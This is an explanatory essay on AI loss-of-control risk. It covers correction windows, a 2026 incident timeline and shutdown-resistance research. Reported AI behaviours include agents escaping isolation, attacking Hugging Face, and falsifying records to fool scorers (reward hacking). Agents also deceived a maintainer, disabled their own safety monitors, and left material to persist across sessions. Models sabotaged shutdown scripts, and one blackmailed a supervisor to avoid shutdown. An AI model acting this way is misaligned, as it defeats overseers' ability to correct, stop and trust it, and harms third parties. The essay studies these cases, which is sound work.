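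Warning shots do not automatically lead to correction. In Gardels' *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026), Stuart Russell recounts a conversation with the head of an AI company, who did not expect governments to intervene effectively before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a larger, perhaps irreversible disaster later. If the executive is right, the many small incidents that Christiano's argument relies on may lead developers to improve their methods without leading governments to act.

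### How much can people learn in time?

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied people can learn from weaker systems. The dispute is about whether people can learn enough, which depends on how many warnings they have time to act on and how much of the danger weaker systems can reveal.

In the example of four doublings, suppose the company deploys a new system after each one. The original system shows the first sign of trouble, three intermediate systems follow, and the fifth is beyond control. Each of the first four fails visibly as soon as the company deploys it, and staff need two months to find the cause and fix it in the next system.

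- **At a steady four months per doubling,** the failures come at months 0, 4, 8 and 12. Staff can act on all four before the last system arrives at month 16.
- **If each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting from four months,** the failures come at months 0, 4, 6 and 7. Only the lessons from the first two are ready when the last system arrives at month 7.5.
- **If the first doubling takes four weeks,** the last system arrives after 7.5 weeks, before staff have finished dealing with even the first failure.

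Suppose that without correction, the last system would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Weaker systems can reveal part of this risk, and each warning that staff act on halves what remains of that part. The rest of the risk comes from faults that appear only in a system strong enough to take control. All these numbers are invented, but they help show where the disagreement is.

| Share of the risk that weaker systems can reveal | No warnings acted on | Two | Four |
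|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Half | 40% | 25% | 21% |
| A tenth | 40% | 37% | 36% |

Christiano's optimism is justified in the cases near the top right of the table, where weaker systems reveal most of the danger and people have time to respond. Yudkowsky expects the outcomes in the bottom row, where even four successful corrections barely help. A slower pace helps a great deal if weaker systems reveal all the risk, but very little if they reveal only a tenth of it.

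Ord also warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recursive self-improvement could lead to larger jumps in capability between releases, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. If the company in the example made all four doublings in a single release after 16 months, staff would get one warning instead of four. If all of the risk were visible in weaker systems, the chance of catastrophe would be 20% instead of 2.5%, even though average growth would be the same. Large jumps may also weaken oversight methods, because using weaker models to supervise stronger ones becomes less viable in a sudden explosion (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*).

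The incidents of 2026 give the reply some support. OpenAI's long-horizon model misbehaved visibly, and the company corrected the faults it found. Internal tests also caught GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour before its planned release, which is roughly what Marks's argument implies. But GPT-6.2 Astra was better than an earlier model at evading monitors in some tests, so future failures may be harder to see. None of these systems was strong enough to take control, so their faults cannot show how many other faults would appear only in a system that could.

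That limitation applies to any experiment on weak systems, which makes the dispute hard to settle. One commenter on *Irretrievability* places much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If researchers could recognise a plan to resist before the system acted on it, they could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. The researchers would still need to know that their tools worked on a system with a reason to mislead them.

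### Does it matter that the transition is gradual?

Russell calls the stage at which people no longer have a say in what happens a "loss-of-control transition", and says that such transitions are not sharp. The correction window may therefore close gradually, as attempts to regain control become less likely to succeed. Suppose that a shutdown attempt would succeed 95% of the time at the first sign of trouble, and 85%, 60%, 20% and 2% of the time after each of the next four doublings. Waiting for one doubling lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which managers might accept to gather more evidence. Waiting from the second doubling to the third lowers it by 40. Most of the chance of success is lost between the first doubling and the third.

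The essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* questions whether there is a single fatal threshold. The book, by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings greater rewards, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. The essay replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a ladder, and that the book dwells on accidents while ignoring the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. However, people on the lower rungs would have the same experience whether or not the top one explodes, so their safe climb so far is reassuring only if danger tends to increase gradually enough for them to notice.

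A commenter on the essay argues that continuous progress does not remove the problem. At some point people go from being able to observe their failures to being killed by them, and their methods have to keep working after that point. Gradual progress makes this easier if the systems just before that point closely resemble those just after it. But a small increase in capability can still cause a large change in behaviour if it makes resisting the better option for the system, as in the treacherous turn.

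Russell also describes an earlier transition that is much harder to notice, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If loss of control were six years away and a solution needed eight, people would already have passed this point, even though they could still switch off every existing system. Russell reports that most of the people he talks to think this has happened. Their opinion is weak evidence, because nobody knows either length of time. People could still recover by slowing AI development or speeding up safety research, but they could not do so after losing control.

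### Why speed alone does not decide the matter

The calculated windows end when a system reaches a certain capability, but people's ability to intervene also depends on where the system runs and who relies on it. Suppose a system's capability doubles every week, but it runs in one building with no outside connection, and staff can cut the power within an hour. While the system stays confined, they need only that hour to stop it. Rapid improvement is still dangerous because the system may be able to easily find a weakness in its confinement that it could not find a week earlier, so staff have to stop it before the confinement fails.

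If a system's capability doubles only every two years, four doublings would give people eight years to intervene. But if hospitals lose their old methods within five, shutting the system down would do too much harm three years before its capability becomes the problem.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but he told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might still delegate a great deal of thinking to AI systems that are not doing what people want, then struggle to take the work back because nothing else does it comparably well. His best guess is that the future would then follow the wishes of the systems, which would greatly outnumber people. The forum post *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that people would need to solve difficult alignment problems early in a smooth takeoff, even under otherwise optimistic assumptions. It compares humans to plants, which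 move so slowly that a much faster agent would find it hard not to take what they have.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense involves AI doing enough useful work to double world output over four years. People would get more warnings than in a fast takeoff, but they would also have handed over more work to AI by the time they needed to act. If a developer slowed its training to gain time but its customers kept dismantling their alternatives to the system, shutting it down could become too disruptive just as soon as if training had not slowed.

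## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2026 noticed and stopped?

The correction windows calculated so far are hypothetical because no existing system is capable enough to test them, but response times are easier to study. Between May and September 2026, several organisations had to notice and stop AI agents that had gone beyond their limits. The fastest response took less than three hours, and the slowest took almost eight weeks from the day OpenAI staff first saw signs of trouble.

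In the table, "operator" means the organisation running the agents, and each case starts with the first known activity the operator did not intend.

| Case | Start | Operator noticed | Operator stopped it | Disclosure | Longest part of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face | Online from 8 July, attack from 11 July | 19 July | From 5.5 hours after the alert | 21 July | Detection, 11.5 days |
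| OpenAI agents on a public wiki | 24 May | Probably by 21 June | Probably 22 June | 4 September, by outside researchers | Detection, about 4 weeks |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | 10 September, to the Australian government | Unclear, 84 days from access to report |
| UK AISI's test agents | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | 4 August | Detection, up to 3 days |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | After 12 minutes | About 2.5 hours after the alert | 25 September | Decision and execution, about 2.5 hours |

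### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents bypassed this isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

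Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get data that might help them fool the automatic scorer. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get past.

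OpenAI's account gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** A second alert followed after agents had overloaded a shared software service. Responders found that agents had administrator access to it, took it offline and rebuilt it.
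- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** A third alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

Detection took up 98% of the time from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, until OpenAI began stopping them. If the count starts on 27 June instead, the problem was the decision not to stop the run. Responders had already seen the activity and found its source, and stopping the run then would have ended it two weeks before the attack. The responders' advice is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so an alert about probing can look like the test working as intended.

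Information also failed to pass from one team to another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. In measuring response time, detection is therefore complete only when someone who can order a stop understands what is happening. By that standard, OpenAI took 54 days to detect a problem that its staff had seen on about 26 May.

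The repair of 5 July contained the problem but did not prevent it from recurring. Rebuilding the service erased the message board and closed the routes that responders knew about, but it did not remove the agents' tendency to look for a way to communicate. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while agents could use the board, and within a day of the restart its agents had built another board by a different method.

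Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face may also have been lucky. METR found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, but it could not establish why. The attack then became much weaker.

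The Record reported that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. According to the software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. So for most of the ten days before OpenAI told Hugging Face, it was unaware of its role rather than concealing it.

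Stopping the agents also took more than a week after the first stop order. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which it had missed because few people used it. That version was on OpenAI's own machines and was not an escaped copy, yet OpenAI took ten days from the alert to compile a complete list of copies.

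### Notes on a public wiki

The wiki case began earlier and involved a separate group of agents. OpenAI had given them limited web access for research tasks, so they did not need to break out to get online. They began posting on a dormant German developers' wiki on 24 May, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). They seem to have been short of time on their tasks and left answers for one another.

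A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them, but the agents kept editing and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and that the editing stopped the next day. Willison infers that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI took 28 of the incident's 29 days to detect it.

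Even 29 days may be too short an estimate. Another burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that researchers later found agent activity on 12 more websites, some before and some after the dates in their original report. The agents may have stopped using one wiki while continuing elsewhere.

The public learned of the case on 4 September, 74 days after the main activity ended, and only because independent researchers had searched for traces of AI agents online. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some insiders, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. It said publicly that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be written up in research publications. That would explain much of the delay even if nobody planned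 to hide the case, because research findings have no disclosure deadline.

The visitors of 21 June may not have understood what they saw, or may not have told anyone. If they did both, OpenAI had evidence of agents communicating in two different places before the alert of 27 June. The two pieces of evidence together would have made a stronger case for stopping the run than either did alone.

### The Medicare portal and the British tests

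An AI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. Both dates are firm, but they do not show how much of the delay was in noticing the access and how much was in reporting it. The distinction made little difference to the government, which could not use the report to investigate or protect anything until it arrived.

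UK AISI was much quicker. It was running 122 trials of a hacking exercise with seven models, with internet access switched on so that agents could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of these trials took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

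In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

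The institute had still taken up to three days to notice. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic, but it had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. It concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, and both published accounts the next day. OpenAI (2026) also describes a case at Irregular, a company that tests models for it. A model there broke into a real website because the site happened to have the same name as an exercise's fictional target and a configuration error had left the exercise connected to the internet.

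Outsiders reacted before the operator did in three of these cases. Hugging Face cut off its attacker six days before OpenAI's alert, the wiki's moderator began deleting posts almost three weeks before anyone from OpenAI appeared, and the software maintainer refused the code while the agent was still running. Each could protect only one target, and none could stop the agents. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

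### The automatic stop that failed

By September, detection at OpenAI was much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its isolation and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert followed about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

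Detection took about 7% of the total time. The rest includes the time spent deciding what to do and doing it, and any time that passed before staff realised the automatic stop had not worked. An automatic stop can lengthen a response if people wait to act until they know it has failed.

In August, OpenAI had set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. It expected them to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If this rule applied on 20 September, staff should have paused the run about 42 minutes after the first query, but they did so two hours late. OpenAI had also calculated that its improved monitoring would have warned the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate assumes people would have acted on the warning, although they did not act on one on 27 June.

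The case partly supports the idea that developers learn from failures. Nine weeks after the July alert, OpenAI detected an agent on the internet in minutes instead of days. Nine weeks is close to the two months that staff needed to correct each fault in the earlier example of four doublings. But after fixing the slowest part of its July response, the company met a fault in the next part, so one round of correction was not enough. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later, after pausing work with its most capable models.

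### Would these responses have been fast enough?

Most of these responses look fast compared with the calculated windows, which ran from six weeks to 32 months. But at Hugging Face, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to holding administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face recovered, so this was not a point of no return, but it is a measured example of how quickly agents can entrench themselves in an unfamiliar network.

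The table divides each response time by three possible windows. A value above 1 means that the response would have come too late.

| Response | Time until the operator acted | 13-hour window | 6-week window | 7.5-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, 20 September | 2.7 hours | 0.2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| UK AISI's test agents | Up to 3 days | 5.6 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Hugging Face, from 8 July | 11.7 days | 22 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
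| Public wiki | 29 days | 54 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Hugging Face, from the first sighting by staff | 54 days | 100 | 1.3 | 0.24 |

Every response took 7.5 months or less, and all but one took six weeks or less. Only the September response took 13 hours or less, and even that was about as long as the small model in Palisade Research's demonstration needed to spread to three other countries. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's agent was trying to copy itself.

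The slow responses would also matter in the longer windows if capability were growing quickly. In the earlier example of a 7.5-week window, if an operator took 28 days to notice the trouble, as in the wiki case, the first doubling would be over and 3.5 weeks would remain. If an authority heard after 84 days, as the Australian government did, the window would have closed more than a month earlier.

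These figures probably overstate how quickly organisations respond, because they leave out incidents that nobody has noticed. An outside search uncovered the wiki case, and a further search found 12 more sites.

### Did OpenAI lose control of its own computers?

Stuart Russell has claimed that OpenAI lost control of part of its own computing infrastructure. The evidence comes mostly from 19 July, when agents gained full administrator access to the group of servers that ran OpenAI's test environments. They read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and replaced parts of the testing system with versions they controlled.

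Most of this happened after the alert at 12:03. The agents had read the passwords and keys by 14:43. At 17:34, one agent solved its exercise, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The five and a half hours between alert and stop were a tiny share of the total response time, but much of the most serious damage to OpenAI's systems happened during them. A response as fast as UK AISI's would have ended the runs before the agents read the passwords and keys.

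METR can confirm only part of this. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the attack on its own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response. METR found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared software service by 13 July. OpenAI's own account is the only detailed source for everything after that and for all of its response times. The account is fairly credible on how far the agents got, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this.

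Russell is right if losing control means what it does when an intruder breaks into a company's network. For several days, agents could change systems that OpenAI believed only its staff could change. Under the UN panel's broader definition, OpenAI had failed to constrain the agents but had not lost the ability to stop them. Once responders tried, they could end the runs, delete the 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and rebuild the servers. The event therefore falls well short of loss of control as the Safety Report defines it.

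### How these agents differed from an escaping AGI

None of these agents was an AGI, and most were in tests or training, often with safeguards switched off. In experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The results are encouraging for ordinary products, but the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself. They provide little evidence about internal research, where the incidents took place and where a new system is used first.

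The agents were also easy to notice because they overloaded a service, posted tens of thousands of messages and wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word in the sense that the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI had intended, but not in the sense that a model had developed malicious goals of its own. People would probably take much longer to notice a system that was hiding from them.

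Some agents tried to falsify their records. METR found false output in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, all of it on a small scale. In every case it saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but METR's is a reason for caution about relying on transcripts to reconstruct an incident. There was far too much for three people to read in six days, so METR left most of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

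Several of these agents tried to preserve information beyond their own sessions, though there is no evidence that any planned to survive a shutdown. The wiki agents kept pages that helped them work out when their sessions were about to end, and they discussed how to preserve information if that happened, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* and SiliconANGLE. In the British tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

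The same thing happened at OpenAI with more serious results. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. This worked without anyone keeping an agent running, so if a developer ends every run but leaves such material in place, the next model can start from what the earlier agents achieved.

### Where the cases fall on a scale of warning levels

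In February 2026, before any of these incidents, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a scale for judging how close the world is to losing control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. The level on the scale depends on where these appear and how serious they are.

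| Level | Description | Cases that fit, judged by their effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators | None |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | None |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator | Training run of 20 September |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern | Public wiki |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Hugging Face for the most part, UK AISI in part |
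| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale | None |

These placements are a matter of judgement, because the scale treats tests and real use as separate. It makes more sense to place a case by where its effects occurred than by where the agents ran, since an attack on a real company's servers is hardly a controlled test. Going by where the agents ran would put all four cases in the table at level 1. The two dates for the Medicare case are not enough to place it.

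The attack on Hugging Face meets three of the four criteria for level 4. It shows several indicators, because the agents took credentials and access that nobody had given them, pursued the wrong goal competently, and coordinated in a way that got round human control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count as manipulation. The agents also tampered with records, which counts as concealment, and did measurable harm by taking private data and code. The attack does not meet the fourth criterion, widespread incidents in real use. The British case shows clear concealment and several indicators, including deception of real people, but UK AISI found no resulting harm. The wiki case reaches level 3 because agents improvised shared message boards in at least two separate settings at OpenAI, which makes it part of a pattern.

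No case reaches level 5, since corrective measures eventually worked in every case where the outcome is known. The scale does not measure how long they took, so the September run ranks near the bottom, even though it is the only case in which a mechanism built to stop the agent failed when needed.

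## Would a deployed system stop when told to?

When developers stopped their agents in 2026, they mostly ended the runs directly, so they didn't need the agents to obey an order. That works only on machines a developer knows about and controls. The engineer in the opening example had no access to the rented computers, so she depended on the system to carry out her order, and it did not.

### Why a system may resist without wanting to live

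A system needs only a goal that it cannot achieve while it is off to resist shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee would succeed 90% of the time if it stayed on, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling its off switch would raise its chance of success from 72% to 90%. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so researchers call self-preservation an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for achieving others.

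Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this reasoning considers only one goal at a time. A system may also give weight to people's wishes, which can conflict with staying on. In the example, disabling the switch gains the robot 18% of the value of a coffee. If the robot's reluctance to defy people outweighs that gain, it will leave the switch alone. But if the task were worth a hundred coffees and its reluctance stayed the same, it would disable the switch. The coffee argument therefore establishes that a system has a motive to resist, but whether it acts on that motive depends on what else it learned to value in training, and how strongly.

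### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a system a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot's only aim is to do what is valuable to a particular person. It is considering an action but does not know how valuable that action is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

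Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 otherwise.

- **Acting at once** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring to a person who never errs** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains by deferring because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

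If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9. The advantage of deferring has shrunk to 0.2, and human error can easily cancel it. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice a fraction ε of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.99 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.01 × 20 × ε = 9.9 − 10.1ε,

which falls below 9.7 once ε exceeds about 2%. In the first case, the person could be wrong up to 43% of the time before the robot did better by switching itself off.

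| Human error rate | Value of deferring, robot 60% sure | Value of deferring, robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Best alternative | 0 (switch off) | 9.7 (act at once) |

A system that is confident in its own judgement therefore has little reason to defer to people. Sometimes it is right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But as a system becomes more capable, it may grow surer of its own judgement and find more mistakes in people's, and both weaken its reason to defer.

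In the 99% case, almost all the harm from human error comes from blocking good actions. Operators who stop a system at the first suspicious sign will often stop it when it has done nothing wrong, and a system that has learned this has more reason to bypass them.

The system's confidence may also be mistaken. If it is 99% sure that the action is good but the real chance is 60%, it will bypass a person who errs 5% of the time. People then get −2 on average, when deferring would have given them 5.3. The game offers no protection in such cases because the system acts on its own beliefs, even when they are wrong.

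Uncertainty also helps only if the system is uncertain about the part of its instructions that its programmers got wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake was the instruction to maximise satisfaction, and the system is uncertain only about how to carry it out.

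### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, even though it may have reasons to resist. They list four minimum requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
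4. It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

Agents already sometimes fail to meet the third requirement. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring in software they were editing. The company said it had no "satisfying explanation" for this, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

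Even the first requirement is hard to build into a system that maximises a score. The obvious method is to reward the system for its work until somebody presses a shutdown button, and for shutting down after that. Soares and colleagues prove that this gives the system a reason to prevent people from pressing the button if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to make them press it if the reward is too high.

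Suppose a system expects 10 points for its work and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. It could hide a fault, which would lower the chance to 10%, or stage an alarming failure, which would raise it to 90%. Either trick would divert effort from its work, which would then earn only 9 points. The table shows the system's expected score for three shutdown rewards.

| Shutdown reward | Leave the button alone | Hide a fault | Stage a failure |
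|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

The system leaves the button alone only if the shutdown reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If the tricks lose it no points, the reward must be exactly 10. The right reward also depends on how much the system's work is worth. With a reward of 9, the system would start hiding faults if its work became worth 15 points. A system that stages failures ends up switched off, but Soares and colleagues warn that it might do real damage to convince people to press the button.

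One proposed repair makes the system indifferent to shutdown by setting the shutdown reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned. This removes both motives, but an indifferent system also has no reason to keep the button working, so it may not meet the third requirement. Another proposal adds penalties for deception, but the system would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to search for methods the penalties did not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They concluded in 2015 that no proposal met all their requirements.

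Later proposals accept some of these drawbacks. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) suggests giving a system the goal of being shut down. If the system escaped control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn its developer. The paper considers manipulation a less serious danger than Soares and colleagues do, because a system that can reach its own off-button has no need to trick anyone into pressing it. But to get useful work from the system, a developer would have to keep the button out of its reach for a while, and during that time the system would again have a motive to manipulate people.

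Thorstad describes another approach, which trains agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one. Researchers have tested it on small agents that collect coins in a grid and can extend their run by stepping on a particular square. The trained agents choose at random whether to extend it. Thorstad objects that this training reduces performance. If a short run yielded 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent would collect 100, while an agent trained this way would average 50.5. The objection matters most when an agent has to decide for itself how long to run, because an operator who wants the longer run could order it and lose much less.

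### Palisade's experiments and the reply

Palisade Research tested whether real models resist shutdown. The published results, which Thorstad summarises, cover thirteen leading models. Each model worked on a series of maths problems, running a short program to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would trigger a script to shut down its machine. It could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or tamper with the script and carry on. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems.

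Without any instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When they were told to allow it in the user's prompt, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Results varied between versions of the experiment. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier Palisade test in which o3 sabotaged shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite explicit instructions to allow it.

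Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and were confused about which instruction mattered more. The researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, and explained that the model should comply by requesting the next problem as usual. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It did not return when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, although that is when one would most expect a wish to survive to appear.

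A participant in a one-week project run by the training organisation BlueDot checked both results on OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With DeepMind's wording, it never resisted. By the formula used earlier for clean test results, 100 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The participant also noted that, in Palisade's data, models resisted more when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Developers put standing instructions in the system prompt, so a permanent shutdown rule would naturally go there.

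DeepMind convincingly rebuts the idea that these models wanted to survive, but its reply is much weaker against the coffee argument, which doesn't depend on such a wish. If a model tampers with a script because it thinks its job is to finish the problems, it is behaving as that argument predicts. Clear instructions solved the problem because the models gave them great weight, and a misaligned system might not. Operators also cannot foresee every conflict between a task and a stop order, so some ambiguity will remain in real use.

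Anthropic tested 16 models in fictional companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. In a case Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some models behaved harmfully despite explicit instructions not to, although Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in Claude's deployment.

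Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this makes them likely to resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. Palisade's task involved no serious harm, he argues, and an emphatic human request is itself evidence that continuing would be dangerous. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. His argument follows the same logic as the off-switch game and has the same limits. A request to stop changes a system's decision only if the system cares what people want and thinks they may know something it does not. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects a system to lack these traits has to argue for that separately.

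### What 2026 models do

More recent models usually stop when asked. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. They ran 63,000 tests, using 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points in each recording. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their trusted operator.

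Overall, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time in each setting. These rates are not comparable with Palisade's, because the tests differ and the models in Palisade's tests could disable a shutdown script.

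Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In one version, the operator's request arrived as ordinary text. In another, they hid a false request, which the agent should have ignored, in a file or query result that the agent read. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature available | Ignored a real request, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
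|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
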